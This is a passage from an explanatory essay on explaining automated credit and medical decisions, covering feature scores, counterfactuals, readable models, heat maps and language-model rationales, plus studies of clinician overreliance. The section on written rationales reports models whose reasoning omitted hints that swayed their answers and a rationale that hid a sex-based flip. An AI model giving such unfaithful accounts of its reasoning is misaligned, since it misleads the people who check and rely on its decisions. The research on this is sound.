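The alternative is to fill the gaps only with values that are plausible given the applicant's known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. The second approach can also mislead applicants. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but postcode reveals income exactly. The second approach would give income and postcode half the credit each, and the officer might tell an applicant that his postcode counted against him when the model never used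 it.

The first approach is therefore safer for describing what the model did, because it always gives a score of zero to an input the model ignores. It can't rule out proxies, though. Ethnic origin could score zero even if the model relied on postcode as a stand-in for it.

Neither approach measures causes in the world. In the sepsis case, where the hour of the blood sample had the highest score, sending the sample at noon would have lowered the model's output without making the woman any healthier. Sarpong and Commey note that feature scores can count as causal only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and that these assumptions are rarely stated by researchers and hold even less often.

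### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes how different explanation methods often rank the inputs to the same prediction differently. In interviews for the study, 84% of participants said they encountered this in their everyday work. The study also compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

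Credit models have the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk prediction, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The rank correlation among the eight shared inputs was 0.43 (Kendall's tau), which could easily be due to chance with so few inputs. These rankings were for the model overall, so they don't show how often the two methods would disagree about a particular refusal. Still, if a lender takes its stated reasons from the top of the list, the reasons an applicant receives could depend on which method the lender uses.

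LIME can also produce different scores for the same applicant from one run to the next, because it generates its variations at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The same study grouped exact ages into bands and compared the change in the age score with the change in the model's output. The two were moderately correlated for SHAP (0.42 to 0.76), but the correlation was only about 0.10 for LIME. Random noise in LIME may have hidden a real effect, though the experiment could not separate this from other explanations.

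The textbook advises investigating the model before sending out an explanation if SHAP and LIME disagree about the top three inputs. Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but there may be no error. In the two-factor example, 20 and 30 were correct answers to one question and 30 and 40 to another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This would spare officers some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both be a poor guide to what would have happened without the missed payment.

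### What nobody can infer from the scores

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large family of methods, a user with feature scores may do no better than guessing at how a model behaves near a particular case. For example, the user may have to guess whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's predicted risk.

The family consists of methods, including SHAP, that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores for an applicant add up to the model's output for that applicant minus the average output over the reference population. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

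Suppose a model's only input is income, the applicant's predicted risk is 60% and the reference output is 10%. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between those two outputs, so income scores 50 points. That score would be the same whether earning slightly more would lower his risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, because it depends only on the outputs at his present income and in the reference population. The proof extends this to many inputs by showing that, for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both.

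The theorem has two main conditions. The type of model must be flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and the reference population must include cases outside the range the user is asking about. Under these conditions, a user who tries to tell two behaviours apart from the scores has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing, because her guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%. If she is guaranteed to recognise 70% of the models in which income lowers the risk, for example, she can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 30% of the others.

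This result covers the worst case, and the scores could be more reliable for models trained on real data. The team therefore trained neural networks on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and on three collections of images. They tested whether the scores showed which way an input moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but users could not know in advance when they would.

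The networks for the tabular data were small, and many lenders use tree-based models instead, so the experiments do not show how SHAP would perform at the courier's bank, but they make it unreasonable to assume that it would perform well. If a provider invites officers to read scores as predictions of what would happen if an input changed, it should already have tested those predictions on its own model.

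Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if, for someone who already knows a model's output, it narrows the models that could have produced both the output and the explanation to a less complex set. SHAP scores have a related problem with decision trees: they fail this test for trees in general but pass it for shallow ones. The guarantees are therefore strongest for the simple models that least need explaining. Günther and colleagues also note that a provider can shape what feature scores show.

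Some commentators find it hard to imagine that explanation methods like SHAP, in their current form, would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. This seems right for SHAP scores on their own, but the credit officer and the lending policy can provide much of what Article 86 requires.

Both results concern what a user can learn from the scores alone. The bank also has the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% reliability whether small changes to ten inputs affect the output, even if the output cannot change too abruptly. But an officer's question is often much narrower. To find out whether the missed payment decided the refusal, the bank can remove it from the data and run the model once more.

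### Explanation cards

Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the assumptions behind their feature scores, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes help for the people who use the scores. The provider would attach a card to each explanation, with evidence of how stable it is and plain instructions on which conclusions it supports. Users currently have to work this out themselves.

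The paper's example for SHAP is a doctor checking a model's prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and his age has a score of -0.22, while a 53-year-old's age has a score of zero. The model would not necessarily give this patient a higher risk if he were ten years older, because changing his age can also change the scores of his other inputs, such as whether exercise gives him chest pain. In one of the paper's examples, age scores rise with age among patients similar to the one being assessed, but the prediction for that patient falls when the researchers increase only his age.

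The card gives the prediction and then a small chart for each input. The provider makes the chart for age as follows:

1. It finds the 50 patients in the data whose inputs are closest to this patient's. Their highest and lowest values define a local region, which the card states.
2. It plots each patient's SHAP score for age against their actual age and marks the patient in question in red.
3. It fits a regression line through the points, as an estimate of how age affects the prediction in this region.
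4. It takes each patient in the region, varies only their age, and records how the model's output changes.
5. It draws two dotted lines around the largest and smallest of these changes. The space between them is the envelope.

If the envelope is narrow, the doctor may conclude that the line roughly shows how the prediction would change with age for this patient and similar ones. If it is wide, the chart does not show how the prediction depends on age, and the card includes this warning. The card contains no conclusions about what causes heart disease.

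In the paper, a single model of 100 shallow trees produced a narrow envelope for one patient and a very wide one for another. A hospital therefore can't check once that SHAP works with its model and then trust the scores for every patient.

The cards have limits too. In the full example, the "local" region defines similarity broadly, covering men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160. The envelope covers only the patients in the data, so someone with an unusual combination of values could fall outside it. The mathematical standard is also lenient: with a predicted risk of 60%, the scores would qualify as informative under the paper's theorem even if they could vary by a total of nearly 60 points within the region. The charts show the actual variation, which matters more to a doctor than whether the scores pass that test.

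Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP card is rather technical, and they leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misreadings. They designed a different card for loan applicants, based on counterfactuals. Even so, the SHAP card would improve on a bare list of scores, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop when the scores do not support the obvious reading.

### What the officer can truthfully say

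Suppose the officer in the two-factor example has only the original scores, 20 for the short trading history and 30 for the missed payment. She also knows that the reference case is an applicant with neither. She can truthfully tell the applicant:

- "The model rated your risk 50 points higher than that of an applicant with neither factor."
- "Our method attributes 30 of those points to the missed payment and 20 to your short trading history."
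- "The split could be different if we compared you with someone else or used another method."

From the scores alone, she cannot truthfully say:

- "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan." This happens to be true, but she can know it only by running the model again.
- "Your short trading history cost you the loan." Without it, his risk would have been 30%, and the lender would still have refused him.
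- "The missed payment makes you 30 points more likely to default." The score describes the model's output, not the effect of a missed payment on his finances.
- "Your risk will fall once you have traded for another year." A positive score does not establish which way the output would move.
- "Anything with a score of zero made no difference." The trading history scores zero against a reference case who shares it, although removing it would halve his predicted risk.
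- "These scores are my reasons for refusing you." They explain the 60%. She still has to say why the lender draws the line at 25%, and why she thought it right to apply that line to him.

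## Counterfactuals, readable models, heat maps and written rationales

A lender can test a single factor, such as a missed payment. It can also have software search all the inputs for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the application that would have turned the refusal into an approval.

### Finding the smallest change

The software needs the applicant's data, permission to run the model, and a rule for measuring how big a change is. It doesn't need to know how the model works inside. For this reason *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) put counterfactuals forward as a practical way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR. In its basic form, the search solves

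$$x^{c} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

Here x is the real application, x' is an altered version of it, f(x') is the score the model gives the altered version, and t is the pass mark. The function d measures the distance between the two applications. The 2017 paper suggests

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies from person to person. A 1,000-euro change in debt therefore counts for little if applicants' debts vary widely. This distance also tends to favour altering a few inputs and leaving the rest alone, which makes the answer short enough to tell someone.

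Suppose the courier tries a second lender, which has a simple scoring formula but keeps it secret. Everyone starts with 44 points. The formula adds 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly income and 6 for each year in business. It subtracts 4 for every 1,000 euros of existing debt and 3 for every 1,000 euros requested. The lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. The courier earns 2,200 euros a month, has been in business for a year, owes 5,000 euros and wants to borrow 12,000, so he scores 38 and the lender refuses him.

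The table assumes median absolute deviations of 500 euros for income, four years for time in business, 2,000 euros for debt and 5,000 euros for the loan.

| Change that would have brought him to 50 points | Distance |
|---|---|
| Three years in business instead of one | 0.50 |
| A loan of 8,000 euros instead of 12,000 | 0.80 |
| Debts of 3,500 euros and a loan of 10,000 | 1.15 |
| Income of 2,800 euros a month instead of 2,200 | 1.20 |
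| Debts of 2,000 euros instead of 5,000 | 1.50 |

Every row is a valid counterfactual. Software that returns only the nearest one would return the time in business, the one thing he can't speed up. The officer could truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with three years in business and everything else the same, but not that his short trading history was the only reason for the refusal, because a smaller loan would have worked too.

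The distance rule strongly affects the answer. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. With a poorly chosen distance, the search produced a student with a grade-point average of minus 1.6. With the distance above, it changed exam scores and left earlier grades alone.

It also changed the race of every black student in the example. One of them would have needed to score 33.5 on the exam and be white to get an average predicted grade. That is good evidence that the model's output depended on race, and a student could take it to a regulator. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention race isn't evidence that the model ignored it. The white students' counterfactuals didn't mention race, and they came from the same network. An officer therefore can't use a counterfactual about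 income to reassure an applicant that his ethnic origin played no part.

### Why a counterfactual is not yet recourse

Some counterfactuals call for changes a person can't make, such as getting younger or, in the courier's case, adding two years to his business by next week. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes a person could make. Their software lists workable changes and excludes ones like giving up a doctorate or holding half a credit card. It handles linear models, which add up weighted inputs, like the one the courier's second lender uses. In their illustration, an applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open a savings account and a retirement account.

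The software can also prove that no such change exists. An ordinary search that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it may have missed a change that would work. The proof matters to an officer who is about to give advice, because a person with no route to approval is better off knowing it. Ustun and colleagues point out that the same model may leave an applicant a way to succeed at one threshold but none at a stricter one.

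A lender may base its advice to rejected applicants on the input at the top of a list of feature scores. To test this shortcut, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measures how many applicants rejected by a credit model could gain approval if they changed only the top-ranked input.

Even a feasible change may alter other inputs. If the courier earns the extra 600 euros a month by borrowing 3,000 for equipment, the new debt takes away the 12 points that the extra income added. Inputs also change over time. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to earn more and reach that balance at 34, and she assumes that being older, earning more or saving more than $14,000 won't count against her. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false.

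Their explanation card for loan applicants therefore states when its advice applies. In one example, using old German credit data, the card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It says the advice holds for any larger sum as long as she doesn't open a checking account. It also says that a new job or another dependant could change the decision.

The lender may also replace its model while the applicant is saving. Researchers usually respond by recommending a bigger change that most plausible replacement models would also accept. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested this on 39 datasets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They issued recommendations, assumed that people followed them, and then replaced the model. Safer recommendations pushed people towards the profiles that were already most common among successful cases. In most settings, they were also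 associated with a wider gap between demographic groups in how much people had to change.

Ganesh and colleagues think lenders should carry some of this burden. A lender usually trains several models of similar accuracy before choosing one, so it could choose the one under which the most past recommendations still hold. If a randomly chosen replacement has a 50% chance of approving an applicant who followed the lender's advice, the chance that at least one of three such models would approve him is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But this figure applies to one applicant at a time, and the lender has to pick a single model for everybody. In the experiments, even the best available replacement sometimes rejected applicants who had followed the advice. A lender that wants its advice to be reliable could promise to honour it for a year, whatever the new model's output, and accept the occasional loss.

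Advice can also stop working if enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an employer whose model favours programmers with a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants could study for the degree or install a tool that posts something every day. If many choose the tool, a busy record stops indicating skill, the next version of the model ignores it, and the employer rejects them again.

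In a simulation based on college admissions, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% once the team refitted the model. The team had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real ones, so the figure illustrates the risk more than it predicts what would happen in practice. Advice to change something that causes the outcome held up in every simulation, though König and colleagues also construct a theoretical case in which it fails. This gives the courier's bank a fairly clear reason to suggest paying off debt, which makes him a safer borrower and will probably still improve his score under a later model. Switching to a more respectable e-mail provider wouldn't make him a safer borrower, even if it would flip today's score.

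The same rule is stricter in medicine. The 2017 paper gives counterfactuals for a model of diabetes risk, including one in which a woman's score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. A doctor can use that to see what the model responded to and to check whether the laboratory entered the right figure. It isn't a treatment plan, because according to the paper, choosing an intervention would require an accurate causal model, which counterfactual software doesn't use.

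### Models a person can follow

If the courier's second lender printed its formula, he would see that he was 12 points short and could work out the alternatives himself, so nobody would need to search for them. A readable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, like this lender's four-line points table.

Developers build readable models from the same kind of records as black boxes, but they fix the form in advance, for example as a points table, a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and let software find the most accurate version of that form. The explanation is perfectly faithful because it is the model. The officer can say "you scored 38, you needed 50, and here is where the points came from" without the qualifications that feature scores require. Even SHAP becomes straightforward if a model adds up a separate effect for each input because, as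 Günther and colleagues explain, the scores then correctly show how the output would move.

The best-known case for readable models is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't match its output in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it doesn't know which. Rudin wants institutions to look for a readable model first, and not to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well.

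Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. She adds that a typing error in COMPAS's long questionnaire can go unnoticed, and that a defendant can't work out that it changed his score, although he could with three rules.

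The argument about unfaithful explanations is very strong against LIME, which fits a simple imitation of the model, but weaker against counterfactuals. The statement "With a loan of 8,000 you would have been approved" is exactly true of the model, because the model itself produced the approval. However, each counterfactual covers very little of the model's behavior.

Her argument also depends on how much less accurate a readable model is. For tables of meaningful inputs, the difference is often little or nothing. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, an old statistical method that adds up weighted inputs, for predicting clinical outcomes. Machine learning performed better only in comparisons with a high risk of bias.

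The evidence from credit is more mixed. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, compared 41 methods on eight sets of loan data and found that several of the complex ones beat logistic regression. But *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, presents a readable model that matched neural networks on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Logistic regression can also be hard to read, since nobody can follow a sum of 60 terms. A lender can't know in advance whether a readable model will be less accurate, so it has to build both kinds and compare them on its own applicants. Even a small gain in accuracy may be worth having, because a more accurate model can also refuse fewer people who would have repaid.

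The case for readable models is much weaker with images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a points table for pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. One compromise is to build readable parts into a neural network. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) studied one such system, Proto-Caps, in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. Proto-Caps estimates from CT scans whether a lung nodule is malignant. It also rates features radiologists already look for, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is, and shows a typical example of each. Its developers reported 93% accuracy for malignancy.

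A radiologist can look at the scan and disagree with a rating. But she can't recompute the malignancy estimate from the ratings, because the network calculates it from an internal description of the examples. She also can't follow how the network decided that an edge was sharp. Only the ratings in Proto-Caps are therefore readable, which is useful but falls short of what Rudin has in mind. Free text raises the same difficulty. A points table can't use a referral letter until somebody turns the letter into entries such as "smoker: yes". If a language model does this, nobody can follow how it chose the entries, even though the table itself is readable.

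Whatever the data, a readable model can't show why its inputs are legitimate grounds for a decision. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a readable model on pneumonia records and found that it rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients so intensively that they did better than others. Doctors could spot the rule because the model was readable, but they needed medical knowledge from outside the model to see that sending asthmatics home because of it would be dangerous.

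The courier's second lender has the same gap in its explanation. Its table shows that each year in business is worth 6 points. If he asks why he should lose out for having a new business when his income is steady, the officer needs evidence that newer businesses default more often and an argument that it's fair to hold this against him. Even a perfectly readable model can leave him without recourse if his age counts against him.

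### Heat maps

Heat maps are a common way to explain a model's output when the input is an image. The software overlays colour, typically red, on the regions of a patient's scan that most influenced the output. It needs the scan, the trained network and the output to be explained, such as a high score for pneumonia.

The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works deeper in the network, where the image has become a coarse grid of detected patterns. It weights each pattern by how strongly the pneumonia score depends on it, adds the weighted patterns together, and enlarges the resulting grid to fit the scan, which is why its maps look like soft blobs. Other methods cover one patch of the scan at a time and record how far the score drops.

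Some of these methods depend surprisingly little on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so its heat maps should change. Heat maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change. But Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp and attractive outlines, and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM gave nearly the same picture after the team had scrambled the upper layers.

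The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Again, some of the maps hardly differed from those of a properly trained network. The team likened them to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture, regardless of the task. A doctor may well be convinced by a map that neatly traces the heart and ribs, even though a network that had learned nothing about the task could have produced it too.

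Passing these checks is a minimum requirement. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested whether the maps from eight methods found the abnormality in medical images, changed when the model's weights changed, and stayed stable when a model was retrained. Every method failed at least one test.

Even a heat map that passed every test would show only which parts of the image the network's output was sensitive to. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Both highlight the dog's face. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the same point about a chest X-ray. The highlighted region may contain cloudy lung tissue,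 but also the edge of the heart and a blood vessel, and the map doesn't distinguish between them. Günther and colleagues quote Ghassemi and colleagues' complaint that such methods leave people "to decide what a given explanation might mean". Readers who hope the network is right will probably decide that it detected the pneumonia.

A radiologist might truthfully tell a patient, "The software's score depended mostly on this part of your lung. I looked there and found an area of infection." The second sentence is the justification, and it rests entirely on what she saw herself. The heat map is more useful to her when it looks wrong. If the hottest spot is the hospital's label in the corner of the film, she has a good reason to disregard the score.

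### Written rationales

A written rationale is a prose explanation of an output, produced by a language model. It is easier to read than the other forms but harder to assess. The language model receives the case, the output and an instruction to explain, then generates text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. It does not consult a record of how the output was produced. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that such text is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse.

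It matters a great deal which model writes the text. If a language model assessed the courier's application and then explained its assessment, the explanation at least comes from the system that produced the output. But a bank may score applicants with decision trees and have a language model write a paragraph about each score. The language model had no part in the scoring and can use only what the bank gives it, perhaps the application, the score and a list of SHAP values. If the list is misleading, the paragraph will be too, and it will leave out the numbers that might have made an officer suspicious. It may be clear and even correct, but nobody should present it as an explanation from the scoring system.

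Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can look up the true explanation. One approach is to add a factor to a case and check whether the rationale reports its effect correctly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts a rationale as faithful if it mentions the added material when, and only when, that material changed the decision, and trains a model by rewarding rationales that meet this standard. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures describe the reasoning that models write before they answer, which people sometimes assume is more candid than an explanation written for a user.

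Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that newer models fall for planted hints less and less, so tests of this kind reveal less each year. They measured something else, which is whether a rationale helps an outsider predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to judge cases from seven datasets, among them heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. Five other models then had to predict each model's answer to a similar case, differing in one or two details, first without the rationale and then with it. The score is

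$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with rationale} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if the predictors are right 70% of the time without rationales and 79% with them, the score is 9/30, or 30%, because the rationales removed 30% of the errors.

Rationales helped for all 18 models, with scores between 11% and 37%, which is solid evidence that they carry some information. But they left most of the errors in place, and Mayne and colleagues found that random variation in the models' answers explained only a minority of the shortfall in the two models they checked. The average combines very different results across subjects, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas.

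In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the rationale led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight on, killing four men and sparing four women, and its rationale cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to intervene. In the breast-cancer cases, rationales were nearly twice as likely to mislead in this way when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy, a factor an oncologist would want explained honestly.

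One of their experiments is directly relevant to the bank's second model. The team replaced each rationale with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. Predictors did slightly better with the model's own rationale in every comparison. The average score for the Claude models was 30.2% with their own rationales and 28.0% with borrowed ones, and the largest gap for any family was 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models have some access to their own workings. That may be right, but the gap is small, so most of what makes a rationale useful is available to an outsider who has seen only the case and the answer. A fluent, sensible rationale is therefore weak evidence that a person or model has inspected how the output was produced.

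The predictors in this study were language models, so applicants and patients might get more or less out of the same text. An officer or doctor also can't tell from an average whether the rationale on her screen is one of the misleading ones. She can often learn more by testing it. For example, if the text attributes the decision to a missed payment, she can rerun the model without that payment. Until she has done so, she can say only that a language model wrote the account and that she has checked its facts against the file.

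### The forms compared

The table compares each form of explanation, including feature scores, with what an affected person may want from an answer. "Checking" means checking the facts behind the decision.

| Form | Understanding | Checking | Contesting | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Partial; they divide up the output relative to a reference case | Good for noticing an input that is wrong or out of place | Weak; the ranking can change with the method | Poor; a high score doesn't mean that changing the input would help |
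| Counterfactual | One exact fact about the model | Good if the input it changes is the one recorded wrongly | Strong if it changes race or sex; no reassurance if it doesn't | Good only if the change is possible, improves the person's real position and survives a new model |
| Readable model | Complete for the calculation | Very good; the person can redo the sum | Strong; the rule itself is open to attack, and the institution must defend it | Good if the person can change enough of the inputs |
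| Heat map | Shows where, but not what | Can expose reliance on a label or a device in the image | Weak | None |
| Rationale by the model that decided | Easy to read; partly faithful on average, sometimes badly misleading | The facts it cites can be compared with the file | Supplies claims to test, which may not be the real grounds | Unreliable until someone reruns the model with the suggested change |
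| Rationale by a second model | Easy to read; limited to what the institution passed on | As above | Weaker still; its author took no part in the assessment | As above |

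## Whether explanations help professionals catch wrong recommendations

All these forms of explanation could in principle help a professional notice a mistake, such as a sepsis score that depends on what time a blood sample was taken. A doctor who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one can only pass it on, and repeating the system's explanation doesn't justify it.

Most studies comparing decisions made with and without explanations have been in medicine. Explanations usually make clinicians trust a system more, but there is much weaker evidence that they help clinicians reject its mistakes. Some explanations seem to increase overreliance.

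### Measuring right and wrong recommendations separately

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 100 patients and gets 90 of them right. A doctor who always follows it is also right 90 times. A colleague who thinks about each recommendation correctly diagnoses 80 of the 90 patients the system got right and 7 of the 10 it got wrong, 87 in total. The first doctor is right more often, but he catches none of the system's mistakes.

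An experiment on overreliance has to report accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. To show what the explanation added, it should also compare people who see an explanation with people who see only the AI's output. The pilot described in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* couldn't show overreliance, because all the diagnostic advice was correct and participants could do well just by agreeing with it.

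### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of case, for lay people and for doctors. The paper is the preprint of an article published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a benign mole. An AI model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. A second model, GPT-4V, wrote the rationale to explain the first model's answer.

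With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales produced the biggest gain when the AI was right and the biggest loss when it was wrong. They had the best average only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

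$$\tfrac{10}{12}\times 13.4 \;-\; \tfrac{2}{12}\times 21.1 \;\approx\; 7.7$$

If the two effects stayed the same size, people who read the AI's rationales would do worse than people with no AI whenever the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. The rationales mainly made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra loss from seeing rationales rather than just the answer was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.035).

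Participants were also poor judges of the rationales. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people did better with rationales than with heat maps or similar images, most clearly when the dermatologists had rated the explanations poorly. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

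For example, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma and gave the rationale that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The photograph did show some asymmetry, but a lay person would not know that benign moles can be asymmetrical too, so checking the rationale against the photograph would have made the wrong answer more convincing. When the AI was wrong, rationales also made participants' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

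### Physicians naming skin diseases

The task was harder in the second experiment, where 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs and entered up to three possible diagnoses per photograph, without seeing the patient or any medical history. The photographs covered 34 conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time.

Working alone, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the AI's answer gained most, about 26 points, and those who also read a rationale gained least, about 18. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), so it doesn't show that rationales make the AI's help less effective, but it gives no sign that they help.

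When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians, unlike lay people, resisted the AI's mistakes. The lead author told Columbia DBMI that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

These figures are weak evidence for that, though it is plausible. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would get the same score. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their overreliance was much easier to see.

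The team gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. More students than physicians were "deferential", which the team defines as getting cases right only when the AI did. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, though the measure has a similar weakness. Someone who knows little about skin disease will probably misjudge the difficult cases the AI got wrong, even if they ignore its advice. This would also explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

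Rationales had one clear benefit for physicians by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Without the AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). With rationales, the correlation was 0.49, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. This could help a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. If she knows she is unsure, she can order a test or tell the patient so.

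The team also varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy, but showing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although this was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians who saw rationales, the share rose by 19 points. With 153 physicians divided among eight combinations of display and order, that is a difference of roughly four people. This is enough reason to test procedures in which doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, but it does not yet show that they work.

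### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

A radiology experiment appears to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short clinical description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

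The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard answer. The 7.2-point difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). The list of five raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over no AI, which could be chance.

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists adopted its diagnosis are less clear-cut. Where the table shows a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct.

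| Format | Cases the AI got right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

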